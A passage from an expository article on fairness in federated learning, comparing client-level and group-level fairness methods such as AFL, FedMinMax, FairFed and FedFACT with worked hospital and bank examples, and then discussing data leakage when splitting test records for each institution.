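At C, for example, the FedAvg model errs on 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26% of patients. The same calculation gives error rates of 12% at A and 16% at B, so the differences between the hospitals come entirely from their mix of patients.

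With two groups, the difference between clients $k$ and $j$ is

$$L_k - L_j = (p_k - p_j)(e_1 - e_0),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of group 1 at client $k$. Between C and A this is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. If the model serves both groups equally well, the second factor is zero, and all hospitals have the same error rate whatever their mix of patients. Equality between groups therefore brings equality between hospitals. The error on the worst-served group is also a ceiling for every hospital, including one that joins later, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

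The reverse is less reliable. Perfect equality between A and C would close the gap between the groups, because the two hospitals have different mixes of patients. But if the mixes are similar, near-equality between hospitals is weak evidence of a small gap between the groups. Two hospitals with 14% and 16% of their patients in group 1 would be only 0.4 points apart, even if the groups were 20 points apart.

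### Equal hospitals with unequal groups, and the opposite

Suppose group 1 made up 15% of the patients at every hospital, as it does in the federation as a whole. The model would err on 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 30% = 13% of patients at each hospital. Loss parity would hold, and comparing the hospitals would not reveal that group 1 had three times the error rate of group 0. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) could not help, because moving weight between hospitals with identical mixes would leave the total weight on each group unchanged.

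In *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning*, Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2021) created almost exactly this situation with census records. They divided the records evenly among clients, trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and formed groups by gender and income. DRFA, a variant of AFL that needs less communication, was 82.0% accurate at the worst-served client, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across clients, but only 20.2% accurate on the worst-served group. FedAvg's results were nearly identical. Because the groups were defined partly by the income being predicted, the low figure probably reflects high earners whom the model classified as low earners. The gap would probably be smaller between groups defined by gender alone.

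A medical example is less extreme. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FairFedMed*, divided 16,681 patients of a Massachusetts eye hospital among three simulated sites with slightly different mixes of patients, and trained models to detect glaucoma. With one existing method, PromptFL, the AUC on three-dimensional eye scans was 0.783 at one site and 0.781 at another. At the same two sites, it was 0.730 and 0.734 for Black patients, and 0.865 and 0.842 for Asian patients. Each site had only about 90 Asian patients to test on, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The formula above also applies only loosely, because the AUC is not an average over patients. Even so, comparing only the overall AUCs of these two sites would have suggested no problem.

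Groups can also have equal error rates when hospitals do not. Suppose group 1 makes up 15% of patients at every hospital, and the model errs on 10% of each group at A and B, but a faulty scanner raises this to 25% of each group at C. The two groups then have equal error rates at each hospital and across the whole federation, where both rates are 10.3%. But C's patients are two and a half times as likely as the others to get a wrong result.

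The formula does not cover this case, because a group's error now differs between hospitals. Using it anyway can be misleading. If the hospitals had their original mixes, the same fault would still give error rates of 10%, 10% and 25%. Someone who knew only these rates and the mixes might divide the 15-point difference between C and A by 0.7 and infer a gap of 21 points between the groups, although the model serves them equally well within every hospital.

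### What reweighting the hospitals can achieve

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, worked out when protecting the worst-served client also protects the worst-served group. Worst-group fairness requires the highest group error to be as low as possible:

$$\min_w \; \max_a \; e_a(w).$$

Their proof, which assumes that a group's error is the same at every client, goes as follows.

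1. Worst-client fairness amounts to training for the least favourable weights on the clients, as AFL does. The quantity to minimise is $\sum_k \lambda_k L_k$.
2. Replace each $L_k$ with the average of the groups' errors and collect the terms for each group. The result is $\sum_a \mu_a e_a$, where $\mu_a = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p(a \mid k)$.
3. Every weighting of the clients is therefore also a weighting of the groups. But the only group weightings that can arise in this way are mixtures of the clients' compositions.
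4. If these mixtures include the least favourable weighting of the groups, the model that is fair to the worst-served client is also fair to the worst-served group. Otherwise there is no such guarantee.

In the example, the weight of group 1 is $0.10\,\lambda_A + 0.30\,\lambda_B + 0.80\,\lambda_C$. This is 15% if the hospitals' weights are their shares of the records, 40% if the weights are equal, and 80% if C has all the weight. No weighting of the hospitals can bring it below 10% or above 80%.

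Whether that range is wide enough depends on which models are available. Suppose the hospitals can also choose an "even" model, which errs on 23% of each group. The table compares it with the FedAvg model and with the earlier model that satisfied worst-client fairness, which errs on 14% of group 0 and 24% of group 1. Each entry is a model's average error at a given weight of group 1.

| Weight of group 1 | FedAvg model | Worst-client model | Even model |
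|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (shares of records) | 13% | 15.5% | 23% |
| 80% (all weight on C) | 26% | 22% | 23% |
| 100% | 30% | 24% | 23% |

Worst-group fairness selects the even model because its highest group error is 23% rather than 24%. But the even model has the lowest average error only when group 1 has more than 90% of the weight, which no reweighting of the hospitals can achieve. This may not be a loss, because the even model makes 15 fewer errors in group 1 than the worst-client model but 765 more in group 0. Worst-group fairness can require trade-offs as extreme as those of worst-client fairness.

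The two requirements always coincide if each group has a client containing only that group, because the mixtures then include every possible weighting of the groups. For example, if a clinic that served only group 1 joined the three hospitals, its error rate would be that of group 1, and worst-client fairness would also select the even model. The requirements can also coincide by chance, if a client's composition equals the least favourable weighting.

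The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. Two sexes and three age bands make six groups, so a federation would need at least six clients, each serving only one group. General hospitals typically serve several of these groups.

### Reweighting groups instead

Papadaki and colleagues proposed FedMinMax to protect groups regardless of how they are distributed across clients. The method applies the adversary's weights to the groups and requires each client to know which group every training record belongs to.

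1. The server starts with group weights $\mu_a$ equal to the groups' shares of all records, here 0.85 and 0.15.
2. In each round, it divides each group's weight by the group's share of the records and sends the clients these ratios with the current model. At the start, all the ratios are 1.
3. Each client multiplies the loss on every record by the ratio for its group and takes one training step using all its records. It returns the changed parameters and the average loss on each group it holds.
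4. The server averages the parameters by number of records, as in FedAvg.
5. The server combines the clients' reports into one loss for each group and uses these losses to update the group weights, as AFL does with client weights.

A step from the FedAvg model of the same size as in the earlier AFL example gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A record from group 1 now counts 1.9 times as much as one from group 0, whichever hospital holds it. C's influence on the shared model rises from 2% to 3%, compared with 10% after the AFL step.

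FedMinMax helps C's patients mainly through similar patients at the other hospitals. Even if group 1 had all the weight, C would have only 11% of the influence and A would have 53%, because A holds 800 of the 1,500 records from group 1. The result is more reliable than AFL's because, in the extreme case, FedMinMax fits the model to 1,500 records, while AFL fits it to C's 200.

Each client takes a single step per round using all its data, so the server's average is exactly the step that one computer holding all the records would take. Papadaki and colleagues prove that FedMinMax therefore produces the same model as centralised training with the same settings. FedMinMax probably needs more communication than FedAvg, because FedAvg clients can take many steps between rounds.

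### A test with 40 clients

Papadaki and colleagues compared FedMinMax with FedAvg, AFL, q-FedAvg and TERM in simulated federations of 40 clients. Under equal access, every client had the same mix of all groups. Under partial access, half the clients had some of the groups and the other half had the rest. Under single access, each client had only one group. If their proof is right, AFL should match FedMinMax under single access but not necessarily in the other two settings.

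One dataset consisted of images of ten types of clothing, with each type treated as a group. Another came from an American census survey, and the task was to predict whether a person has a job. The researchers divided the people in this survey into either six groups by race and employment status or nine by race alone. The table gives the loss on the worst-served group, where lower is better. The clothing and employment tasks use different measures of loss, so their figures cannot be compared.

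| Groups | Method | Equal access | Partial access | Single access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types of clothing | FedAvg | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.463 |
| | AFL | 0.494 | 0.425 | 0.307 |
| | FedMinMax | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.309 |
| Race and employment | FedAvg | 0.486 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
| | AFL | 0.470 | 0.529 | 0.386 |
| | FedMinMax | 0.383 | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| Race alone | FedAvg | 0.556 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
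| | AFL | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.547 |
| | FedMinMax | 0.545 | 0.546 | 0.546 |

AFL matched FedMinMax only under single access, and the final group weights fit the explanation. Shirts were the hardest type of clothing to recognise, and FedMinMax gave them 37% to 38% of the weight in all three settings. Under equal access, shirts were a tenth of every client's images, and AFL's weight for them stayed at 10%. Under partial access, the clients with shirts also held four other types. If they had equal numbers of each type, AFL could give shirts at most 20% of the weight, and it gave them 17%. Under single access, it gave them 38%. q-FedAvg and TERM often did better than AFL when clients held several groups, but they did not match FedMinMax.

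The protection increased the loss for the other groups. With the clothing images under equal access, switching from FedAvg to FedMinMax raised the loss on trousers from 0.046 to 0.191 and the average loss over the ten types from 0.170 to 0.218.

These experiments confirm the mathematics but provide less evidence about groups of people. Some of the groups were types of clothing, and others were defined partly by employment status, which overlaps with the answer the model has to predict. When groups were defined by race alone, FedMinMax reduced the worst-served group's loss by only 0.01 to 0.03 compared with FedAvg.

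Papadaki and colleagues also used an artificial dataset with a single feature and two groups. In the first group, the outcome occurred in 90% of cases when the feature was high and 10% when it was low. In the second group, the figures were 60% and 30%, which made the outcome harder to predict, and even the best possible model had a loss of 0.45. Under equal access, FedMinMax reduced the second group's loss from FedAvg's 0.487 to 0.451, almost the minimum, while the first group's loss rose from 0.214 to 0.310. Like worst-client fairness, worst-group fairness prioritizes the highest loss even if most of it is noise.

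### When a group's error differs between hospitals

The proof assumes that, within a group, features and outcomes follow the same distribution at every client. This assumption fails if one hospital has a faulty scanner, or if hospitals differ in which patients they give a laboratory test. The error for the same group can then differ between hospitals, so a weighting of the hospitals no longer corresponds to a weighting of the groups.

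FedMinMax still works as a training method here, but it can hide a local problem because it combines each group's results from all sites. If the error rate for group 1 at C rose from 30% to 50%, 32 more of C's patients would get a wrong result, but the group's error rate across the federation would rise only from 30% to 32%.

Zhang and colleagues instead give each pair of client and group a weight. The three hospitals have six pairs, and training concentrates on those with the highest errors. A hospital's error is an average over its pairs, and a group's error is an average over its pairs at all hospitals. Neither can exceed the error of the worst pair, so keeping that error low limits both, even if the same group fares differently at different sites. On the evenly divided census records, their method, FMDA-M, raised accuracy on the worst-served group from FedAvg's 20.3% to 70.2%, but lowered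 accuracy at the worst-served client from 82.1% to 75.3%.

Some pairs have too few records for a reliable estimate of their error. Group 0, for example, has only 40 records at C. Papadaki and colleagues compared weights for pairs with weights for groups on photographs of animals and vehicles, with each type of object as a group and all groups present at every client. With weights for pairs, the worst-served group's loss was 0.358 with 10 clients and 0.381 with 40, as the same photographs were divided among more clients. With weights for groups, it was 0.352 and 0.351. Separate weights for each client could not help here because the clients' data did not differ within a group. They might be worth the loss of precision at real hospitals, where data within a group may differ.

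Both methods depend on knowing patients' groups. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, point out that medical records often lack accurate information on race, religion or sexual orientation, and that privacy law may restrict collecting it. Their method needs only a minimum group size, $\rho$, as a fraction of all records. In training, it gives extra weight to the fraction $\rho$ of records with the highest losses across the federation. The same loss threshold applies to all clients, so a hospital with many badly served patients contributes more records to this fraction.

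No group that makes up at least $\rho$ of the records can have a higher average loss than the worst fraction $\rho$ of records. This limit covers every group that large, including ones nobody has thought of, but it can be very loose. In the example, $\rho$ = 15% is enough to cover group 1. The worst 15% of records under the FedAvg model include all 1,300 errors, so the limit is an error rate of 87%, far above group 1's 30%. If $\rho$ is too small and the average loss has almost no weight, the optimal model gives every answer the same probability.

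### Fairness for whom?

Taik and colleagues gave their review the subtitle "Fairness for Whom?" because researchers often define fairness between clients without saying whom they want to protect. In a federation of hospitals or banks, a definition that refers only to servers and clients leaves out the patients or customers, who are affected by the model's errors.

They also criticise the evidence, because fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested their methods on data from the field in question. Most divided a standard dataset among artificial clients. Of the papers on group fairness, only one was both motivated by a real federation and tested on data from one. The criticism also applies to the FedMinMax and FMDA-M papers, which cite hospitals and banks as motivation but test their methods on census records and ordinary images.

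*FairFedMed*, which appeared after the period covered by the review, is somewhat closer to practice because it includes a simulated federation with chest X-rays from two real institutions. At one of them, PromptFL's AUC was 0.817 for White patients and 0.709 for Black patients. Li and colleagues also tested their own method, FairLoRA, which trains a small part of the model separately for each group and raised the AUCs to 0.856 and 0.823. However, they selected the images so that disease was equally common at both institutions, which removed a difference that real hospitals would face.

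Defenders of client-level fairness can reply that institutions have their own interests and are free to leave. Yashwanth and colleagues point out that such departures can cause the whole federation to collapse. *FairFed* (2021) presents a method for group fairness that can also aim for uniform accuracy across clients, on the grounds that clients are reluctant to collaborate if the model works badly on their own data. One parameter sets the balance between the two aims.

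Hospital A's error rate is 11% if it trains alone, 12% with the FedAvg model, 15% with the worst-client model and 23% with the even model. The more the federation does for group 1, the more reason A has to leave. If A left, it would matter to patients too, because the federation would lose more than half of its records from group 1, the group to which most of C's patients belong.

This is a good reason to respect the no-harm condition, but it does not answer the criticism. Taik and colleagues themselves argue that a federation needs several kinds of fairness at once. In their example, competing banks train a shared fraud-detection model that should work well for every bank and for the different groups among each bank's customers. An institution's willingness to stay is also weak evidence that the model serves all its patients well. Hospital A's managers may be content with a 12% error rate,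 but they cannot tell from it that the model errs on 240 of their 800 patients in group 1.

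## Group gaps inside one institution and across the whole federation

Hospital A's managers could discover the problem by comparing the model's errors on the two groups among their own patients. The difference is the hospital's local group gap. The same comparison over all clients' records together gives the global group gap. Under the FedAvg model, the three local gaps and the global gap are all 20 percentage points, because the example assumes the model performs equally well on a given group at every client. Without that assumption, either kind of gap can be zero while the other is large.

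The gap can concern errors, approvals or any other result that one can compare between groups. For a bank that approves or rejects loans, let $r_{s,k}$ be the share of applicants from group $s$ that the model approves at client $k$. The local and global gaps in demographic parity are then

$$G_k = r_{0,k} - r_{1,k}, \qquad G = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1).$$

Suppose two banks have 1,000 applicants each. At the first, 80% belong to group 0 and 20% to group 1, and at the second the shares are reversed. The first bank approves 70% of the applicants in each group, and the second approves 30%.

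| | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0 |
| Second bank | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 24 points |

Neither bank has a local gap, but group 0 gets loans far more often. One can see why by splitting the global gap into two terms:

$$G = \sum_k P(k \mid S=1)\, G_k \;+\; \sum_k \big[P(k \mid S=0) - P(k \mid S=1)\big]\, r_{0,k},$$

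where $P(k \mid S=s)$ is the share of group $s$ that applies to client $k$. The first term is an average of the local gaps, which is zero here. The second depends on where the groups apply. Group 0 is concentrated at the bank that approves more people, and this term is 0.6 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 24 points.

In the opposite case, the two banks have equal numbers of applicants from each group. The first approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and the second approves 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. The local gaps are +20 and −20 percentage points. Overall, each group has an approval rate of 50%, so the global gap is zero. But an applicant from group 1 at the first bank doesn't benefit from the second bank's higher approval rate for that group.

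The faulty scanner at hospital C is a milder version of the first case. It raised the error rate there from 10% to 25% for both groups. No hospital has a gap between the groups, but most of C's patients belong to group 1, so the error rates across the federation are 10.1% for group 0 and 11.6% for group 1. The right remedy is to repair the scanner, not to adjust how the model treats the groups.

### What a decision reveals about a person's group

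Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, worked out when the two gaps can disappear together. They measure a gap by the mutual information between a person's group $S$ and the model's decision $\hat{Y}$, which is the number of bits by which knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group. The global disparity is $I(S;\hat{Y})$. The local disparity is $I(S;\hat{Y} \mid J)$, where $J$ is the institution that holds the record. This is the average of the mutual information within each institution, weighted by number of records. Mutual information is never negative, so opposite biases at two banks cannot cancel in this average, and the average is zero only if every local gap is zero.

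Both disparities split into two parts, one of which they share:

$$I(S;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(S;\hat{Y} \mid J) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

The unique part is information about the group that the decision carries and the institution does not. If men and women apply to both banks in equal numbers and the model approves all the men and none of the women, the decision reveals the applicant's sex, so the unique part and both disparities are each 1 bit.

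The redundant part is information about the applicant's group that one could get from either the decision or the institution. In the first bank example, a rejected applicant probably applied to the second bank and so is probably in group 1. Someone who already knows the bank learns nothing more about the group from the rejection. The masked part is information that one can get only by combining the decision and the institution. In the second bank example, an approval alone gives no information about the applicant's group, but an applicant approved at the first bank is probably in group 0.

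The first example has only redundant information (0.042 bits), and the second has only masked information (0.029 bits). Both values are small because information grows roughly with the square of the gap, but 0.042 bits still corresponds to a gap of 24 points.

To calculate the unique part in general, Hamman and Dutta consider every joint distribution that keeps the relationships in the data between group and decision and between group and institution. The relationship between decision and institution may vary. The unique part is the lowest local disparity among these distributions, and the other two parts follow by subtraction.

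Removing all local gaps eliminates the unique and masked parts but can leave the redundant part, so the global gap may remain. Removing the global gap may leave the masked part. Both gaps vanish only if all three parts are zero. The redundant part must be zero if every institution serves the same mix of groups, but a federation can't choose its members' patients. Hamman and Dutta give the example of one hospital that serves mainly White patients and another that serves mainly Black patients. Even when institutions differ in this way, the redundant part is zero if the masked part is zero and the model approves the same share of people at every institution.

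Closing the global gap without opening a local one can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that 70% of the first bank's applicants and 30% of the second's would repay a loan, regardless of group, and that a perfect model approves exactly those people. Both banks would then have to approve the same share of applicants. Any share between 30% and 70% requires at least 400 wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants, which cuts accuracy from 100% to at most 80%. Closing only the global gap requires 240 wrong decisions, but it opens a local gap at one or both banks.

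The loss of accuracy depends on the choice of demographic parity, because the perfect model already satisfies equalised odds within each bank and overall. Hamman and Dutta's analysis also covers equalised odds, if one calculates the information separately among people with the same true outcome.

They also treat the trade-off as an optimisation problem, finding the lowest error rate that keeps the global and local disparities within chosen limits. The problem is convex, and the clients only have to report how many people they have in each combination of group and outcome. The solution is a lower bound on the error rate of any method that meets those limits. It doesn't account for how well the available features predict the outcome, so a real model will usually do worse.

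In one experiment, Hamman and Dutta trained a FedAvg model on census records held by two clients. The unique part was largest when both clients had about the same share of women. As the shares moved apart, it shrank, and the redundant and masked parts grew. Local correction is therefore least likely to close the global gap when a federation's members serve very different populations.

### Controlling the gaps during training

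FairFed, the 2021 method that can also aim for uniform accuracy, was an early attempt to control the global gap. Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, describe how its server gives more weight to clients whose local gap is close to the global one. In each round the server calculates the distance $\Delta_k = |G_k - G|$ for every client. It then lowers client $k$'s weight by

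$$\beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta}),$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average distance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. A client closer than average gains weight.

This reweighting has no effect in either of the bank examples. In the first, both local gaps are 24 points from the global gap, and in the second both are 20 points from it. In each example, both distances equal the average, so the weights don't change. FairFed can help when some clients' data would produce a fairer model than others', but it cannot correct a gap that comes from how the groups are distributed between clients whose local gaps are equally far from the global gap.

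The server can calculate the global gap exactly if each client reports how many people it has in each group and how many of them the model approves. FedFair, another method from 2021, instead estimates the gap by averaging the gaps that clients measure on their own records. This is a good estimate if every client's records are a random sample from the same population. Local and global gaps then differ only by chance, so averaging reduces the noise and there is little reason to distinguish them. Otherwise, the average omits the second term of the formula for $G$. For the two banks in the first example, the estimate would be zero instead of 24 points.

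A more recent method limits both kinds of gap. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedFACT*, let a federation set one limit for the global gap and a separate limit for each client's local gap, then look for the most accurate models within these limits. They argue that hospitals need the local limits because each hospital uses the model on its own patients and has its own legal duties. Every client ends up with its own model. The version that works during training repeats these steps:

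1. Each client combines the shared model with a local one, and gives more weight to whichever has the lower loss.
2. It measures its local gap and its contribution to the global gap. The global gap is a sum of such contributions, so the server only has to add them up.
3. If a gap exceeds its limit, the penalty for it rises. Each client adjusts the penalty for its local gap, and the server adjusts the one for the global gap.
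4. The penalties determine how much each kind of mistake costs for each group at each client. The clients use these costs in the next round of training.

A second version uses similar costs to adjust the predictions of a trained model. It lost less accuracy in most of the tests, but it needs to know a person's group to make a prediction, and a bank may not be allowed to use that information.

The table shows results for predicting income from census records at five simulated clients, with groups defined by sex. Zhang and colleagues varied the relationship between sex and income across clients and set the limits at one point.

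| Method | Accuracy | Global gap | Largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.3% | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| FairFed | 81.9% | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| FedFACT, global limit only | 82.1% | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| FedFACT, local limits only | 81.2% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| FedFACT, both | 81.2% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| FedFACT, both, after training | 81.3% | 0.5 | 2.9 |

With only a global limit, the global gap almost disappeared, but one client still had a gap of nearly ten points. Adding local limits lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points. The largest local gap still exceeded the limit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the finite number of records.

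Across four datasets divided in this way, limiting both gaps during training lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 7.7 points compared with FedAvg, while limiting them after training lowered it by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Looser limits do not necessarily recover much of the loss. On records of criminal defendants, limiting the gaps during training lowered accuracy by 8.6 points when both limits were zero, and raising the limits to four points recovered only 1.2 points of accuracy.

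### Letting each institution correct its own model

Institutions in a federation may want different fairness criteria. A hospital that decides who gets a scarce treatment may want demographic parity, while another that screens for a disease may want equalised odds or no correction at all. Zhou and Goel therefore separate training from fairness correction. The clients first train a shared model using FedAvg with no fairness requirement. Each client then corrects its own copy using its own data, criterion and definition of the groups. This correction requires no further communication, and no client has to reveal figures about race or sex to the server.

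They tested two corrections, both aimed at equalised odds. One retrains only the last layer of a neural network, with an added penalty for differences between the groups. The other randomly changes some of the model's answers, using a set probability of a positive final answer for each of the four combinations of group and original answer. The client chooses the probabilities that give the fewest errors while satisfying equalised odds.

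Suppose a hospital's model catches 90% of the sick in group 0 and 70% in group 1, with false alarms for 10% of the healthy in both, and that 30% of patients are sick. The random correction cannot improve the predictions for group 1 because it adds no new information about those patients. The solution with the fewest errors leaves group 1's predictions unchanged. In group 0, it changes 22.5% of the positive predictions to negative and 2.5% of the negative predictions to positive, which lowers the detection rate to 70%, the same as in group 1. This levelling down inside a single hospital benefits no patient in group 1 and would be hard to justify for a treatable disease.

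Retraining the last layer may avoid this, because it can find a better rule for group 1. Zhou and Goel divided the records of criminal defendants among four clients. When the division was very uneven, retraining brought the average local gap close to zero. In the most uneven case it also raised accuracy above FedAvg's. The random correction did better when the clients were more alike. FairFed's results varied widely between runs.

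Local correction requires enough records from each group. When Zhou and Goel tried an even more uneven split of the data, one client had no records for one combination of race and outcome, and the other three had one each. They could not measure equalised odds with that split and dropped it. Hospital C, with only 40 patients from group 0, would have similar difficulties.

Local correction also does not address the redundant part of the global gap. If each of the two banks in the first example checked its own decisions for demographic parity, it would find nothing to correct.

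### What joining does to an institution's own gap

Joining a federation can make an institution's local gap larger or smaller. Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri found that clients with a large gap when training alone tend to get a fairer model from FedAvg, while clients with a small gap often get a more biased one. A few biased clients can influence the shared model enough to affect every client.

Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, asked whether federations that try to correct bias do better. The task was to predict income from census records in 20 American states, with each state as a client. By removing records, they increased sex bias in ten states and marital-status bias in the other ten. They then trained shared models with three correction methods, one a form of worst-group training, and measured each state's gap in demographic parity.

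Compared with an ordinary model that a state trained alone, the federation consistently reduced the gap in states with a large bias of the kind it was correcting, but often widened it in states with the other kind. With one method, however, states biased by sex gained more from a federation that corrected for marital status, and vice versa. Corbucci and colleagues suspect this depends on how the two attributes are related in the data.

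A state could also correct for bias while training alone. Compared with this stricter baseline, joining reduced the gap in only a minority of states. Vermont was one of the few where it did so consistently. More states gained accuracy than fairness. This comparison applies the no-harm condition to groups of people, and most members of these federations did not meet it. Corbucci and colleagues recommend that, before using the shared model, every client compare it with a fair model of its own.

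Forming separate federations for the two kinds of bias reduced the gaps further but slightly lowered accuracy. To form such federations, institutions have to tell one another how biased their data are, which a bank or a hospital may be reluctant to do. Much of the bias in this experiment was also artificial and divided the states more neatly than one could expect in practice.

*Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic evidence, using records from 42 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. It compares each hospital training alone, FedAvg, and personalisation with Ditto. The table shows the average local gap in equalised odds, in percentage points. Each hospital's gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either detection rate or false-alarm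 rate.

| Groups | Alone | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Sex | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Age | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |

Joining the federation reduced the average gap considerably, and personalisation did not change it significantly. At the hospital with the largest racial gap, the model trained alone relied more on the patient's recorded race than the shared and personal models did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained at one hospital alone can overfit to biased patterns in that hospital's records.

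Hospitals varied widely around these averages. Those with the largest gaps when training alone gained the most from Ditto, while some with small gaps ended up with larger ones. This fits Chang and Shokri's finding, but part of the pattern would appear even if joining had no effect on bias. A hospital's gain is its gap when training alone minus its gap with Ditto, so if chance makes the first number too high, the hospital will seem both more biased and more helped. Chance matters here because some hospitals had only about 15 deaths in their test data. When FedAvg was the baseline, the correlation between a hospital's original gap and its gain from personalisation was not strong.

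Methods designed for group fairness can also widen a local gap. FairLoRA narrowed the difference between White and Black patients on chest X-rays, but Li and colleagues found that it could widen the difference on FairFedMed's 2D images of the back of the eye. At the second simulated site, FairLoRA raised the AUC compared with PromptFL from 0.701 to 0.727 for Black patients and from 0.731 to 0.812 for White patients, so the gap grew from 0.030 to 0.085. At the third site, the AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.788 for White patients and fell from 0.732 to 0.710 for Black patients, although the fall is within the variation between runs. Whether the second site's result counts as fairer depends on whether one gives more weight to the gap or to how well the model serves the worse-off group.

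An institution's gap can depend on which of several about equally accurate models the federation chooses, even when the method stays the same. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, trained 400 shared models for each of several tasks, varying the random starting parameters, the number of rounds and the number of clients in each round. For two tasks based on census data, they took 50 models with accuracy across the federation within 0.4 or 0.8 points of a baseline and measured the gap between men and women at individual clients.

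The gaps differed considerably between clients and often from the global gap. At most of the clients shown, the model with the smallest gap was also close to the most accurate, so choosing it would sacrifice little accuracy. At a few, the fairest models were clearly less accurate. Some of the apparent benefit of choosing among models is probably luck, since the best of 50 measurements tends to look better than it is.

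Models that were equally accurate across the federation also differed in accuracy at individual clients. When Heilmann and colleagues required models to match the baseline at 90% of the clients, they found none for the income task, even with a tolerance of four points. They propose that the server offer the whole set of models so each client can choose the one that suits its data. If a federation keeps only one model and selects it by average accuracy, chance determines which institutions get the large gaps.

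## Measuring each institution's result on held-out data

To find out which institutions got the large gaps, a federation has to test its model at every institution on held-out data, which are records it did not use for training or tuning. Loss parity, the no-harm condition and the local group gap matter because the model will make errors on new patients, and a badly designed test can make the model appear to meet any of these requirements when it does not.

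### Splitting the records

Each hospital normally sets aside part of its own records for testing, often a fifth. This gives A 1,600 test records, B 360 and C 40. A random split works well if every record comes from a different patient. If patients have several records each, a random split puts some of a patient's records in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

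This overlap is almost unavoidable with a random split. If a patient has $m$ records and each goes to the test set with probability 0.2, the chance that a given test record has at least one companion in the training set is

$$1 - 0.2^{\,m-1}.$$

That is 80% for a patient with two records and more than 99% for a patient with four. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public collection of brain-tumour images and traced 201 of its 1,600 test images to an older dataset, which contained 3,064 images from 233 patients. For 192 of the 201, the training set included another image of the same patient.

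Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured how the split between training and test data affects scores for Parkinson's disease models. One dataset had six or seven voice recordings from each of 32 people. The AUC for recognising the disease was 0.892 with a random split and 0.780 when all of a person's recordings were kept in the same set. The two tests differed in a few other settings, so the split may not explain the whole drop. A second dataset had about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, and the model predicted how severe their symptoms were. Here only the split changed, and the share of variance the model explained, $R^2$, fell from 0.105 to −0.037, which is worse than always predicting the average.

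Which records must stay on the same side of the split depends on the data. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports a finding by Yağış and colleagues that splitting brain-scan slices at random inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55%. In eye clinics, images of a patient's two eyes can end up on different sides of the split. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* kept all sentences from the same medical abstract together because they share a topic and often a vocabulary.

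The main danger for fairness is that this inflation differs between institutions. Suppose that A has one record per patient, while C's 200 records come from 50 patients. A random split would inflate only C's score, so the gap between A's and C's scores would look smaller than it is. The score of the model that C trains alone would probably be inflated even more than that of the shared model, since C's own model can memorise its few patients more easily. C's gain from joining would then look too small.

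In a federation, a patient treated at both A and C may be in A's training set and C's test set, and neither hospital can detect this from its own records. If patients have a national health number, the hospitals can agree on a rule that puts each patient in the same set, training or test, at every hospital, for example based on the last digit of a scrambled version of the number.

If the hospitals will use the model on future patients, the test records should also be later than the training records, because equipment, treatments and the mix of patients change. The data must still be split by patient, because the same person can appear in both periods, as *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out. A hospital can remove returning patients from the test set, or score them separately if the model will be used on them. That study split its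 data by patient only, partly because some public datasets shift their dates to protect privacy.

A federation also needs data to tune settings such as $q$ in q-FFL, $\lambda$ in Ditto or the number of rounds. Heilmann and colleagues describe the usual arrangement between institutions, in which each client keeps one subset for validation and another for the final test. If the federation tunes on the test set, it will choose a setting partly because that setting happened to do well on those patients.

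Datta and Miranda Soberanis give an extreme example of test data influencing a model. They had blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity in each. When they selected the most informative measurements using everyone's diagnosis and then split the data, the AUC was 0.998. When they made the selection using only the training patients, it was 0.711. Selecting measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUC. It is still safer for hospitals to use only training records when calculating the averages they share for scaling.

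Finally, the test set needs enough patients from each group. C's 40 test patients would include about 32 from group 1 and 8 from group 0, so one more error in group 0 would raise that group's error rate by 12.5 percentage points. C can keep the groups in the right proportions, but that doesn't make the test set larger. Cross-validation would help, because the federation would train five times, leaving out a different fifth of C's patients each time, and C would get a test result for all 200. However, every hospital would have to take part in five full training runs, and the results would measure the training method, not the particular model that C will use.

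### Whose patients to test on

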